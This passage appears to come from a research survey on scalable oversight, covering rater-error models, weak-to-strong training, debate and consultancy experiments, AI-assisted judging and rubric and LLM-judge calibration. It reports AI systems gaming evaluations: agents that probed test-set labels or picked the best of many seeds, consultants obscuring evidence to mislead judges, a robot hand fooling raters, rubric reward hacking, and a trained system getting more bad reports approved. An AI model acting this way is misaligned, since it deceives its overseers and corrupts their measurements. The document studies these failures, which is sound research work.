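Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, let the error rate vary. If a rater's true preference would match the recorded choice with probability p, and the chance of a flip is ε, the probability of the recorded choice is

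(1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p).

One method estimates ε, the probability that a pair of answers has the wrong preference label. The estimate is based on the length of the answers, how predictable their wording is to a language model, and the gap between the model's own scores for them. Training ignores a pair if ε is 0.5 and reverses the preference if ε is higher.

Xu and colleagues' method can learn that raters make more mistakes on long answers, but not that they favour long answers. It uses the size of the difference in length but not which answer is longer, so it assumes a rater is equally likely to err whether the better answer is longer or shorter. It also assumes that the rater's original judgment is sound and that outside factors, such as distraction or tampering, corrupt it afterwards. This assumption fits a tired rater better than one who lacks the knowledge to judge.

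### Raters who differ in reliability

*Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* (2024) adjusts the Bradley-Terry model for how closely a rater's feedback is likely to match their true preferences, given what they know and how well they can judge. In a test where raters were likely to be unreliable, the resulting model gave more weight to factual accuracy than models trained with existing methods. The adjustment requires an estimate of what each rater can judge, which is itself difficult to obtain.

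Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, try to learn reliability from the comparisons themselves. They multiply the difference in rewards by a reliability s, which depends on information about the rater, such as age or other demographic details:

1 / (1 + e^(−s(r_A − r_B))).

A rater with s = 0 chooses at random, and one with a negative s tends to choose the worse answer. The program alternates between improving the rewards and improving the reliabilities, holding the other fixed each time. The proof that this works requires starting values already close to the true ones.

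Suppose that experts prefer answer A to answer B 80% of the time and lay people prefer it 20% of the time. One explanation is that A's reward is higher by 1.39 and reliability, s, is 1 for the experts and −1 for the lay people. Another is that B's reward is higher by 1.39 and s is −1 for the experts and 1 for the lay people. Both fit perfectly, and asking the same groups about other answers would not help, because reversing the sign of every reward and every reliability leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Liu, Lu and Sun rule out this reversal by assuming that part of the formula for reliability is known in advance, which in effect requires the organiser to decide beforehand whom to trust.

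A model in which reliability depends only on the rater also cannot describe someone who judges clumsy answers accurately but polished ones inaccurately. To do that, it would need to include what the rater notices in each answer.

### Modelling what the rater believes

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) proposes interpreting feedback in light of what the rater thinks the AI system did. The robot hand that moved in front of the camera got good ratings because people thought it was grasping the object. An organiser who knows this can conclude that people value grasping rather than a hand in front of a camera.

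Here is an invented example with numbers. A rater scores programs out of 10 but can see only whether they pass a few tests. When a program passes, she thinks there is a 90% chance that it works, and when it fails, she thinks there is a 10% chance. She gives an average score of 8.2 to programs that pass and 1.8 to those that fail. If W is the value she places on a working program and B the value she places on a broken one, then

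0.9W + 0.1B = 8.2

0.1W + 0.9B = 1.8,

so W is 9 and B is 1. A broken program that passed her tests should therefore get 1 in training, even though she gave it 8.2.

The organiser has to know what the rater believed, and her beliefs have to vary. If she thought every program had a 50% chance of working, the two equations would have the same left-hand side and could not separate W from B. Lang and Forré analyse when such ambiguity remains. They also tentatively suggest taking the rater's beliefs from the internal representations of a language model adapted to imitate her. The method also works only if the AI system can detect which programs are really broken, including those whose faults the rater misses.

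### Can values be separated from errors?

Suppose a rater always picks the longer of two reports. She may want accurate reports and mistake length for accuracy, or she may like long reports and judge length perfectly. She could even want short reports and get every choice wrong. These explanations all predict the same choices, so watching her choose between more reports will never show which is true.

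In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) divide behaviour into a person's values and a planner, the process that turns those values into choices, including any mistakes it makes. They prove that for any behaviour and any set of values, some planner would produce that behaviour from those values.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation of a person's behaviour does not help separate their values from their biases. An explanation that includes the person's real values and all their biases must contain enough information to reproduce everything they do. An explanation in which they want exactly what they choose needs little more than a description of their behaviour, so it is about as simple, or simpler. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we have to add normative assumptions, which no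 amount of observed behaviour can supply.

Organisers routinely make such assumptions. Those who use the Bradley-Terry model assume that people tend to choose what they value, and Liu, Lu and Sun assume part of the reliability formula. Once these assumptions restrict the possible explanations, the data can determine the rest, but the answer is only as reliable as those assumptions.

The argument is also weaker for factual labels. Whether a legal citation exists does not depend on anyone's values, so a librarian can measure the layman's errors directly. The argument matters more when a rater compares whole answers, because her choice mixes beliefs about facts with preferences about style and content. Even then, the organiser can learn more than her first choice. If she picks the longer report but changes her mind when she learns that its figures are invented, most people would say she made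 a mistake. This assumes that better-informed judgments reflect her values more closely, which few raters would dispute. Discovering that the figures are invented is the harder problem.

### Weak-to-strong generalization

So far the organiser has needed a model of how raters err. Another possibility is that a capable model already knows enough to see past its supervisor's mistakes. Researchers test this by having a weak model label examples, training a strong model on those labels, and checking whether the strong model becomes more accurate than the weak one. They measure success by the performance gap recovered (PGR):

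(student's accuracy − weak supervisor's accuracy) / (accuracy with true labels − weak supervisor's accuracy).

If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student 70%, and a student trained on true labels 80%, the PGR is 0.5.

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues introduced this test in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). They trained GPT-4 on labels from a model about as capable as GPT-2, and encouraged it to keep its own answers where it was confident. On language tasks, the trained GPT-4 performed close to GPT-3.5. The results were worse for predicting which chatbot answers people would prefer.

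A strong model can outdo its supervisor because it learned a great deal in earlier training. It may already represent whether a sum is correct, for example, and need the labels only to show that correctness is what it should judge. If the supervisor's mistakes are scattered, correctness predicts the labels better than anything else the model could easily learn. But if the supervisor tends to approve of long answers, length may predict the labels better than correctness does, and the model will learn to judge by length. Training it for longer can make this worse, because networks tend to learn general patterns first and memorise wrong labels later.

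Another version of this test used people as the supervisors, labeling CIFAR-10 photographs. One worker's labels were right 82.8% of the time. A network trained on them without correction reached 85.0% accuracy, a PGR of about 0.22, while Divide-Mix reached 95.2%, a PGR of about 0.98. On the majority labels, which were 91.0% correct, the uncorrected network reached only 87.8%, making it less accurate than its training labels. These comparisons are approximate because the labels and predictions were for different sets of photographs. The workers also knew what trucks and cars look like, and made mistakes mainly because the pictures were small or they were careless. Raters who lack the knowledge to judge could make far more consistent errors.

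### AI agents that look for better training methods

In April 2026, Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* reported a study in which AI agents tried to improve weak-to-strong training. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, gives the technical details. The supervisor was a language model with 0.5 billion parameters, and the student had 4 billion. The main task was to pick the better of two chatbot answers.

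Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers and recovered 23% of the gap. Nine agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days, about 800 hours combined, and cost roughly $18,000. The agents devised their own methods, ran the experiments and shared their findings, and their best method recovered 97% of the gap.

This comparison favours the agents, because they could have their predictions scored on the test set as often as they liked. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that it was essentially a validation set, which researchers use to choose between methods rather than to measure the final result. Some agents trained many copies of a model from different random starting points, kept the one that scored best, and used it to train the next generation. Others found correct labels by changing one prediction at a time and seeing whether the score rose.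 Anthropic says it disqualified entries that gamed the set-up, but choosing the best of many honest attempts on the same test also inflates the score.

Tests on other tasks are better evidence. The best method recovered 94% of the gap when the models judged answers to maths problems. When they judged computer programs, it recovered 47%, which was still about twice as much as the best method the researchers had tuned. The second-best method recovered 75% on maths but made the student worse on programs.

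One of the agents' methods, which recovered 78% of the gap on the main task, is a noisy-channel model much like the Hindi decoder:

1. Ask the untrained student which answer is better, using several wordings and both orders. Its average opinion serves as the prior, the probability before seeing the supervisor's label.
2. Estimate how often the supervisor is wrong, letting the rate vary with the supervisor's confidence, the stability of the student's opinion and whether the two agree.
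3. Combine the prior and the supervisor's label by Bayes' rule to get a probability for each answer.
4. Train the student on these probabilities, then use its new predictions to repeat the calculation. The method does this twice.

Error rates that vary from item to item cannot be determined from the labels alone, so the calculation here uses the student's own predictions to supply the missing information. If the student and the supervisor share a bias, such as favoring long answers, the calculation will count their agreement as evidence that they are right.

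Anthropic also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system, but the improvement of 0.5 points was too small to distinguish from chance. Anthropic describes it as the agents' most effective method, whereas Wen and colleagues identify it as the noisy-channel method. They explain that the untrained model's preferences between answers were too weak to correct many labels. They had asked it to reply only "A" or "B", and suspect that letting it reason first might have worked better. Even so, a method that relies on the model's existing preferences will always have trouble on questions where the model has none.

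### Why weak models are an imperfect substitute for people

A small language model often gets things wrong because it lacks the ability to do the task, and its mistakes may have no pattern that a larger model would recognise. People's mistakes tend to have recognisable causes, such as trusting a confident tone or holding a common misconception. Large models are trained on a great deal of human writing and may be very good at predicting what a person would wrongly believe. Burns and colleagues themselves raised the concern that a student model is more likely to learn its supervisor's errors if it can easily imitate them.

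The supervisor's labels also stay the same during a weak-to-strong experiment, and nobody trains the student to win the supervisor's approval. When developers train a system on human approval, its answers change during training, and the raters' error rates can change with them.

The true labels in such tests can also come from people. The main task in the 2026 study used comparisons from HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, two collections of human ratings of chatbot answers, so recovering 97% of the gap means performing nearly as well as a model trained on those ratings. If the raters shared a preference for long answers, a student could learn it and still get a perfect score.

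A more direct test would train a strong model on labels from people who could not check the answers, then compare its answers with the correct ones. The reading task that misled the Upwork raters would be suitable because its correct answers are known. A model trained on those raters' verdicts could learn either which answers the passages support or which arguments people find convincing.

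## Does helping the judge work better than correcting the judge?

The methods described so far accept raters' errors and try to correct for them afterwards. An organiser could instead try to prevent errors by helping raters judge. Someone who cannot check a legal answer alone might be able to if an AI system found the relevant statute, listed the answer's weak steps, or argued for the other side.

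The assistant also makes mistakes; if it didn't, the judge would be unnecessary. Its help improves her judgments only if she gains more from its correct information than she loses by believing its errors.

### Debate, consultancy and open consultancy

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate, in which two equally capable AI systems argue for opposite answers and a judge picks the winner. Training the systems to win should discourage each from making false claims that the other can refute. This works only if lying is harder than refuting a lie.

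Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which the judge questions a single expert, the consultant. They assign the consultant an answer to defend, which is wrong half the time. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) designed this baseline in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* as a worst case of training on human approval, in which the expert tries to deceive the judge whenever the assigned answer is wrong.

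In open consultancy, the AI system chooses which answer to defend, as it does when people ask it ordinary questions. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) credits the term to Roger (2024), whose version also trains the system to convince the judge. Recchia and colleagues leave out that training, which makes their version easier to beat.

### Experiments from 2022 to 2024

The first experiments with human judges found no benefit from hearing both sides. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues paid 14 writers to read long stories and argue for a right or a wrong answer to a question, with short extracts as evidence. Then 194 Mechanical Turk workers chose between the two answers, with 90 seconds to look at the story. They did worst with the story alone and best with the story and the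 extracts. Adding the arguments to the extracts did not help. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022) added a round of counter-arguments, and accuracy still did not improve.

Michael and colleagues changed the set-up so judges could not see the story at all. The debaters, most of them from New York University's debate team, had read it and could quote short passages, which the software marked as genuine. The judge could question the debaters and decided when to stop. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy, and the debates were about a third shorter. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters and consultants, judges did equally well with debate and consultancy.

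The judges' mistakes suggest that debate may improve as debaters become more skilled. In 46% of the judges' errors in human debates, the honest debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence. In consultancies, 52% of the errors came from consultants obscuring the evidence, and more skilled consultants would obscure it better. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) found a similar pattern with AI consultants. According to Recchia and colleagues' summary, judges agreed more often with stronger consultants and so became less accurate.

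### How the baseline decides the result

A judge who accepts everything a consultant says is right half the time in ordinary consultancy, but as often as the AI system itself in open consultancy. A method can therefore easily beat ordinary consultancy and still be less accurate than accepting the AI system's own answers without oversight.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) had 68 people judge claims about COVID-19. Half held mainstream views about the disease and half were sceptical. GPT-4o played the debaters and the consultant, and could cite reference sources. Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy lowered it from 61.4% to 60.0%.

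In their detailed results, judges ended up right in about 84% of the sessions where the consultant defended the right answer and about 37% of those where it defended the wrong one. The next table uses these two rates to project how the judges would have done with a consultant that was right more often.

| How often the consultant is right | Judge's accuracy after consultancy | Judge's accuracy after debate | Accuracy of accepting every answer |
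|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 61% | 70% | 50% |
| 75% | 72% | 70% | 75% |
| 90% | 79% | 70% | 90% |

Debate's projected lead disappears once the consultant is correct about 70% of the time. This projection assumes judges would treat a more reliable consultant the same way, but judges who knew it was usually right would have reason to trust it more. The consultant might also argue better. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) reports this effect with a language model as the judge.

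Comparing debate with a single consultant also doesn't separate the possible benefit of hearing both sides from that of hearing them answer each other. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) separates the two with double consultancy, in which the judge reads a case for each answer but the two sides do not respond to each other. Most of the improvement over a single consultant came from hearing both sides. On easier questions, judges were right 73.5% of the time with one consultant, 82.2% with two and 82.5% with a debate, compared with 56.7%, 62.0% and 65.7% on harder ones.

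*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) divides the process further, with baselines that include a judge who sees only the problem, one who sees only the system's answer, and one who sees that answer and a critic's first response but no rebuttals.

### Debates about unfamiliar science

People in the Rahman experiment already had opinions about COVID-19. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) instead used ten scientific and technical subjects that few people know about, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Each of the 507 participants took part in one session. Claude Opus 4.5 played the debaters and the consultant, and again had to defend whichever answer it was given.

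Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among judges who read a debate and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% among those who questioned a consultant. The debate group's improvement is statistically significant, but the group started below the 50% expected from guessing. If those judges had lost faith in their first answers and guessed again, they would have made about half that gain. Judging from the percentages, there were about 92 judges in the debate group and 80 in the consultancy group, so chance could easily explain the nine-point difference in their final accuracy.

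Carro and colleagues also put judges into small groups. When they combined the judges' votes, weighting each by the judge's confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Judges who had read a debate were no more accurate after discussing it with others (62.2%) than before (63.0%).

An organiser could have got much more accurate answers by asking an AI system. Carro and colleagues gave the same questions to five commercial models that they considered weaker than the debaters, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. These models were right 84% to 93% of the time before reading any debate. Debate helped the human judges, but not enough to make them useful supervisors of systems that could already answer most of the questions correctly.

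### A test against simple deference

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, a shorter version of the 2025 paper, compared open consultancy with and without extra help. They hired 106 freelancers in the UK through Upwork. Over several weeks, each answered 48 two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery, and translation involving Lojban, an invented language. For each question, the participants

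1. estimated how likely each answer was to be right, using only what they knew
2. read an answer from GPT-4, knowing that it was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", and revised their estimate
3. researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without using AI, and gave a final estimate.

At the second step, half of the participants also received research guidance. This consisted of six questions GPT-4 had written, whose answers might show whether its own reasoning was sound.

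GPT-4's answers were right 75% of the time. After about 16 hours of research each, participants with the guidance ended with 73% accuracy and those without it with 74%, so neither group did better than someone who accepted every answer unread. The difference between the groups was not significant, and the margin of error allows for an improvement of at most about one percentage point from the guidance. Among the 67 participants in the first wave, those with the guidance did slightly worse (72% against 74%), but this did not happen in the second wave.

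Poor guidance is part of the explanation. Experts looked at the questions GPT-4 had written for the 12 problems it got wrong. Each set contained at least one question that would probably lead a non-expert towards the truth, but on average only 39% of the questions would. Even among the questions GPT-4 had marked as high priority, only 55% would. The participants had 20 minutes and no way to tell which questions would help.

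### More research, more confidence in wrong answers

Participants became more confident in GPT-4's answer after reading it and more confident again after their research, even when the answer was wrong. If research is informative and people interpret it correctly, it should on average lower their confidence in wrong answers, though it will sometimes mislead them. These participants were therefore misreading what they found.

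Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that supports what one already believes. Participants' notes support this explanation. Many treated finding nothing against GPT-4's answer as a reason to trust it. One participant, who was wrong, wrote that there was "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI".

Lack of knowledge could have produced some of the same effect. A person with no legal training may find a real exception to the hearsay rule without realising that it does not apply to the case. The experiment cannot separate this from confirmation bias, because everyone saw GPT-4's answer before starting their research. A group that researched first and read the answer later would help show how much the order matters.

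The participants' confidence rose less when GPT-4 was wrong than when it was right, so they could tell the difference to some extent. The guidance made them trust right answers less but did not make them more suspicious of wrong ones.

Recchia and colleagues caution that their results cover two simple kinds of help on two-choice questions and provide little evidence about scalable oversight in general. They did not test a debate with several rounds, and expert judges might resist the bias better. They also say they know of no published test in which human judges did better with an oversight method than with open consultancy by a frontier model. The experiments by Rahman and Carro did not test this, because the consultants could not choose their answers.

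This GPT-4 version is from June 2023. A current system would probably get more of these questions right, so people would have fewer errors to find and it would be harder for them to do better than simply accepting the system's answers.

### Why an earlier experiment looked better

In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), Bowman and colleagues had people answer difficult questions while chatting with a language model. The pairs did better than either the people or the model alone. Participants said they had cross-examined the model and asked it for specific facts, which suggested non-experts could find its mistakes by questioning it.

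Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the conversations. On MMLU, a set of exam questions on many subjects, participants sent an average of 4.5 messages for the questions they got right and 5.6 for those they got wrong. They were most accurate when they sent none. Recchia and colleagues suggest that participants answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest.

A person and a model can get more answers right together than either would alone, even if the person can't detect the model's errors on questions she can't answer herself. Suppose a model is right on 70 of 100 questions and a person knows the answers to 40. The model is right on 28 of those 40 and on 42 of the other 60. If they use her answers for the 40 and the model's for the rest, they get 40 + 42, or 82, right. This advantage disappears once the model also knows everything she knows.

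The message counts do not prove this explanation, since people may have talked longer about harder questions. The pattern was also absent from Bowman's other task, in which participants answered questions about long stories they had no time to read, so few would have known the answers themselves.

Recchia and colleagues then ran a preliminary experiment with questions that participants were unlikely to be able to answer. Each of the 192 participants answered four questions and could chat freely with GPT-3.5. Half first read its arguments for both answers.

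| Who answered | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Participants before any help | 55% |
| Participants after chatting with the model | 69% |
| Participants who also read arguments for both answers | 73% |
| The model alone | 75% |

Reading both arguments made people more accurate when the model was wrong. But it also made them less willing to follow the model in general. Because the model was right on three questions in four, the overall benefit was too small to distinguish from chance. Offering a £6 bonus for good questioning made no difference.

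In 72 conversations, people reached the right answer even though the model had originally got the question wrong. In 40 of them, people noticed contradictions in the model's replies or pieced the answer together from them. In another 20, the model switched to the right answer and argued for it, so the participants had no error to catch.

A judge can also reject a wrong answer for a bad reason. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) contains flawed solutions in medicine, mathematics, science, programming and Lojban, in which experts marked the actual errors. Some items are arguments that are right about a program being faulty but wrong about which part is at fault. A judge who agreed with such an argument would score full marks if she were graded only on whether the program was faulty, but her method might fail on the next program.

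### Dividing the work between people and AI

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) did get better results from people and AI together than from either alone. The task was to decide whether sentences written by Gemini, Google's AI system, were accurate. They used labels from high-quality raters as ground truth for 1,918 sentences.

Their AI rater split each sentence into claims, searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. They ran it 50 times on every sentence, took the most common verdict, and used the share of runs that gave that verdict as its confidence. They accepted the AI's verdict when its confidence was above 62%, and otherwise used a majority vote of people from Prolific, a site that recruits research participants.

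| Who rated | Accuracy on all 1,918 sentences |
|---|---|
| One person | 75.1% |
| Majority vote of people | 80.6% |
| AI | 87.7% |
| AI when confident, otherwise people | 89.3% |
| AI when confident, otherwise people shown evidence | 91.3% |

People were worse than the AI overall, but better on the 280 sentences where its confidence was low. On those, people's majority vote was right 71.3% of the time, compared with 60.5% for the AI. Because these were only about a seventh of the sentences, combining the two raised accuracy by less than two percentage points overall.

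The method does not correct the AI's confident mistakes. The AI got about 236 sentences wrong, and about 125 of those were above the confidence threshold, so no person checked them. Even perfect human raters could not have raised the combined accuracy above 93.5%. Jain and colleagues also chose the threshold using the same sentences they measured accuracy on, which probably inflated the measured accuracy a little.

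### Showing evidence instead of verdicts

Jain and colleagues then showed different groups different parts of the AI's work on the low-confidence sentences. A good assistant should help people when it is right and do no harm when it is wrong. Only the version with search results and quotations, but no reasoning or verdict, did this. When the AI was right, people with this evidence were right 79.3% of the time, compared with 71.3% for people with no help. When the AI was wrong, the figures were 64.0% and 61.5%, a difference that could be due to chance.

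People who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict were right 86% of the time when the AI was right, but did significantly worse than unaided people when it was wrong. The two effects roughly cancelled out. Showing people an argument for each verdict, as in a one-round debate, avoided this over-reliance but did not help when the AI was right. These raters had twice as much to read as raters in any other version, and may have ignored it.

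The participants in the Recchia experiment had GPT-4's verdict before they began their research, whereas these raters could read the quotations without knowing what the AI had concluded. The tasks also differed. A careful reader can often check a factual claim against a web page, but finding a page about a surgical complication does not teach her how to apply the information to a patient.

Some of the final two-point gain, from 89.3% to 91.3%, may have come from practice. Many of the people who received the evidence in that test had already taken part in earlier rounds. By a later round, unaided individuals had improved from 75.1% to 82.7% on the full set, and the combination with unaided people reached 90.3%. The evidence no longer helped significantly by then, and showing the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made people less accurate. An organiser would need to keep testing whether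 the assistance still works.

### Judges who share an assistant

Assistance can make each judge more accurate but a panel of judges less accurate. As an invented example, suppose that judges working alone are right 70% of the time, with independent errors. They then get an assistant that is right 80% of the time. When it is right, 90% of them give the right answer, and when it is wrong, only 40% do. Each judge is now right 80% of the time (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4), but the judges tend to be wrong on the same questions.

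| Number of judges | Majority right, no assistant | Majority right, shared assistant |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 80% |
| 3 | 78% | 85% |
| 15 | 95% | 84% |
| 101 | over 99% | 80% |

With a panel of 101 people, the majority follows the assistant almost every time, so the panel adds almost nothing to the assistant's own answers. Real judges share many errors even without help, so the loss would usually be smaller than this.

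As with the faulty citation guide, the shared errors also make the judges look more accurate than they are. Any two of them agree 76% of the time, which would imply an accuracy of 86% if their errors were independent.

Showing judges evidence may leave them more independent than showing them a verdict, because they still have to reach their own conclusions. Jain and colleagues' results are consistent with this. On the low-confidence sentences, individuals who saw the evidence were right 75.1% of the time and their majority vote was right 84.5% of the time, so they did not all make the same mistakes.

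An organiser who records what the assistant told the judges can also correct for its influence. Suppose the assistant recommends "yes" and nine of the 15 judges agree. A majority vote gives "yes", but the answer is probably "no". We would expect about 13 or 14 judges to agree if the assistant were right, and about nine if it were wrong. Given that the assistant is right 80% of the time, the odds are about 27 to 1 in favour of "no". The best rule here is to accept the assistant's answer only if at least 11 judges agree. This makes the panel right about 95% of the time, compared with 84% for the majority vote.

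This method adds the assistant's answer to the Hindi decoder's model of the channel. The organiser has to find enough of the assistant's mistakes to measure how often judges follow it when it is wrong. The judges' remaining errors also have to be independent. If some of the assistant's wrong answers come with much more convincing arguments than others, 11 judges may agree with one of those answers, and the rule will accept it.

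## Can models of rater error support the oversight of open-ended work?

Researchers have tested the methods described so far mostly on tasks with short answers, such as a word, a diagnosis, or a true-or-false verdict. Much AI output is now longer. Suppose an AI system writes a 30-page report on whether a town should build a flood wall, and lay judges have an hour to decide whether its recommendation is sound.

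The Hindi decoder relied on five conditions: it chose from a closed list of words, a Hindi speaker supplied calibration data, listeners' errors were stable, the errors were roughly independent given the word, and different words produced different transcripts. Few of these conditions hold when raters judge a long report.

### Is there one right answer?

The organiser can create a closed list of answers by asking only whether the report is sound or unsound. This helps only if well-informed people would agree on the answer, and often they don't. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts compared each of 5,651 pairs of research reports, and any two experts agreed 71.4% of the time. If one report in each pair was better and the experts erred independently, each was right about 83% of the time. But they may have wanted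 different things from a report, in which case there is no single right answer to recover. They agreed more about law and science than about art and daily life, so taste probably explains some of the disagreement.

People can agree even less than this. In *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery*, Mao (2026) studied computer-generated research questions in astronomy. Raters read each question with the abstracts of later papers and decided whether those papers had answered the question, partly addressed it, asked it without answering it, or ignored it. They also judged whether the question's premise had held up. Mao, a non-expert, and a professional annotation team independently labelled the same 90 items and agreed on 41% to 44% of the labels.

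Some of that agreement is luck, because two people who choose labels at random will sometimes match. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

The two raters would have agreed roughly 30% of the time by chance. Kappa was 0.17 for both kinds of label, so their agreement was only 17% of the way from chance to perfect.

Mao blames the labels, which careful readers could not apply consistently. The study had only one non-expert and one professional team, so it cannot show how much expertise mattered. It does show that agreement between automated judges is a poor substitute for agreement between people. Two recent language models agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.60, but each agreed with the professional team at only 0.21.

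### Calibration, stability and independence

A Hindi speaker can transcribe an hour of Hindi with modest effort, but an expert labelling a single flood report may have to check its sources and redo its calculations. The expert's depth of knowledge also matters. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) found that an automated judge of research reports agreed more closely with near-experts than with people who knew the subject deeply. An organiser who calibrated the judge against near-experts would therefore overestimate its agreement with the best experts.

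The organiser can build part of a calibration set without an expert by creating items that are certain to be wrong. Mao paired each question with papers retrieved for a different question, which should not have addressed it. The automated judge still marked them as addressing it in 18 of 90 cases, compared with 67 of 90 for the correct papers. This puts its false-positive rate at roughly 20%. But mismatched papers are an obvious error, and judges will probably miss subtle errors more often.

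Verdicts on open-ended work are also less stable than mishearings of Hindi, because they can depend on how the organiser words the question. When Mao replaced the label names with neutral codes but kept the definitions, the automated judge's agreement with its earlier verdicts was 0.57, compared with more than 0.9 when Mao reran it unchanged. Developers also keep retraining their systems, which changes the answers judges see.

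Judges' errors are not independent either. In Wen and colleagues' programming task, students' verdicts correlated at 0.63 with one another but only 0.49 with the truth. If the students had erred independently, the correlation between two of them would have been about 0.49 × 0.49, or 0.24. Something besides correctness must have influenced their verdicts in common. It may have been whether a program passed the two simplest tests, which correlated at 0.59 with their verdicts.

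Finally, lay judges have to give different verdicts on sound and unsound reports. If the flood report uses an outdated rainfall table and none of the judges knows that a newer one exists, they will approve it as often as they would with the right table, so no model of their errors can separate the two versions.

### What rubrics restore

An organiser can replace the single overall verdict with a rubric, a list of specific things to check, such as whether the report gives the cost of the wall. A yes-or-no item restores the closed list of answers, and lay judges can answer many such items from the text. The organiser can also measure a separate error rate for each kind of item.

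*RubricsTree* (2026) tested two ways for automated judges to score AI health advice. Judges that gave an overall score based on general principles agreed with a panel of six medical experts at a kappa of 0.43. When judges used yes-or-no items instead, kappa rose to 0.79.

Some items are harder to judge than they look. In *Leveraging a four-quadrant approach for evaluating Redpine Science* (2026), experts marked whether an answer stated a particular claim. Their agreement was 0.53 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, below the minimum of 0.80 that the study plan had required.

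Someone also has to choose the rubric items. For *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), three people trained in grading business-school cases each wrote their own rubrics, averaging 10.7 items per question. They differed in how they divided up the questions and gave partial credit. In one case, their scores ranged from 0% to 100%.

Experts can make these choices in advance. *DEER* (2025) gives automated judges a fixed rubric and guidance for each task, including background and reference points that help them detect specialised errors. This guidance covers only the mistakes its writers thought of.

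In *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, a white paper from the company Forum AI, Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026) used interviews with senior experts to write detailed standards for AI answers about the news. They report good agreement between two experts who applied the standards to new answers, with alphas of 0.83 and 0.69 on two measures of source quality and 0.72 on neutrality. However, the company was testing its own method, and it is easier to define a reputable source than to define when a report's conclusion follows from its evidence.

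A rubric always leaves something out, and a model trained on rubric scores can exploit the omission. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared a model before and after such training. Strong automated judges preferred the trained model when they used the rubric but the original when they judged without it. A model can meet more of the listed criteria while its answers become less precise, relevant or concise.

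### Correcting an approval rate

Even if judges are unreliable about any single report, the organiser may be able to estimate what share of a large batch is good. Let s be the probability that a judge approves a good report, f the probability that she approves a bad one, and p the share of all reports that she approves. If G is the share that is good, then

p = sG + f(1 − G),

which rearranges to

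G = (p − f) / (s − f).

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and epidemiologists use it to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to automated judges and estimates s and f from a calibration set. If judges approve 90% of good reports, 50% of bad ones and 80% overall, then (0.8 − 0.5) / (0.9 − 0.5), or 75%, of the reports are good.

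The correction still works if the share of good reports changes. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) varied the share of good answers in the calibration set and kept the test set fixed, and the corrected estimate was off by less than 0.7 percentage points on average. Another method was off by 14 points when the shares in the two sets differed most.

However, the correction requires s and f to stay the same, and they can differ even between two AI systems answering the same questions. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had automated judges mark two language models' answers to exam questions. In biology, one judge approved Gemma 3's right answers only 9 percentage points more often than its wrong ones. For Qwen 2.5, the difference was 38 points. When one comparison used the same calibration for both models, the corrected estimate ranked the less accurate model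 higher with high confidence. Fiedler therefore recommends measuring s − f separately for each model before deciding whether they can share a calibration set.

Researchers do not always have the labels to do this. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used an automated judge to find similar comments in reviews of scientific papers. The calibration set contained no pairs in which people had written both comments, so the study had to assume that the judge's error rates were the same for those pairs as for the others. It calls this "a plausible but untested assumption".

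The correction also fails if the judge never reports a problem. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an automated judge that recognised only about a fifth of the known failure patterns in AI agents that handle transactions. If such a judge raised no false alarms and reported failures in 2% of cases, the true rate might be around 10%. But in one batch the judge in the paper reported no failures, so multiplying its reported rate by five would still give an estimate of zero.

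### When training changes the judges' error rates

Suppose the developer trains the flood-report system on judges' approval, and the system learns to get 75% of its bad reports approved instead of 50%.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Good reports that judges approve | 90% | 90% |
| Bad reports that judges approve | 50% | 75% |
| All reports that judges approve | 80% | 85% |
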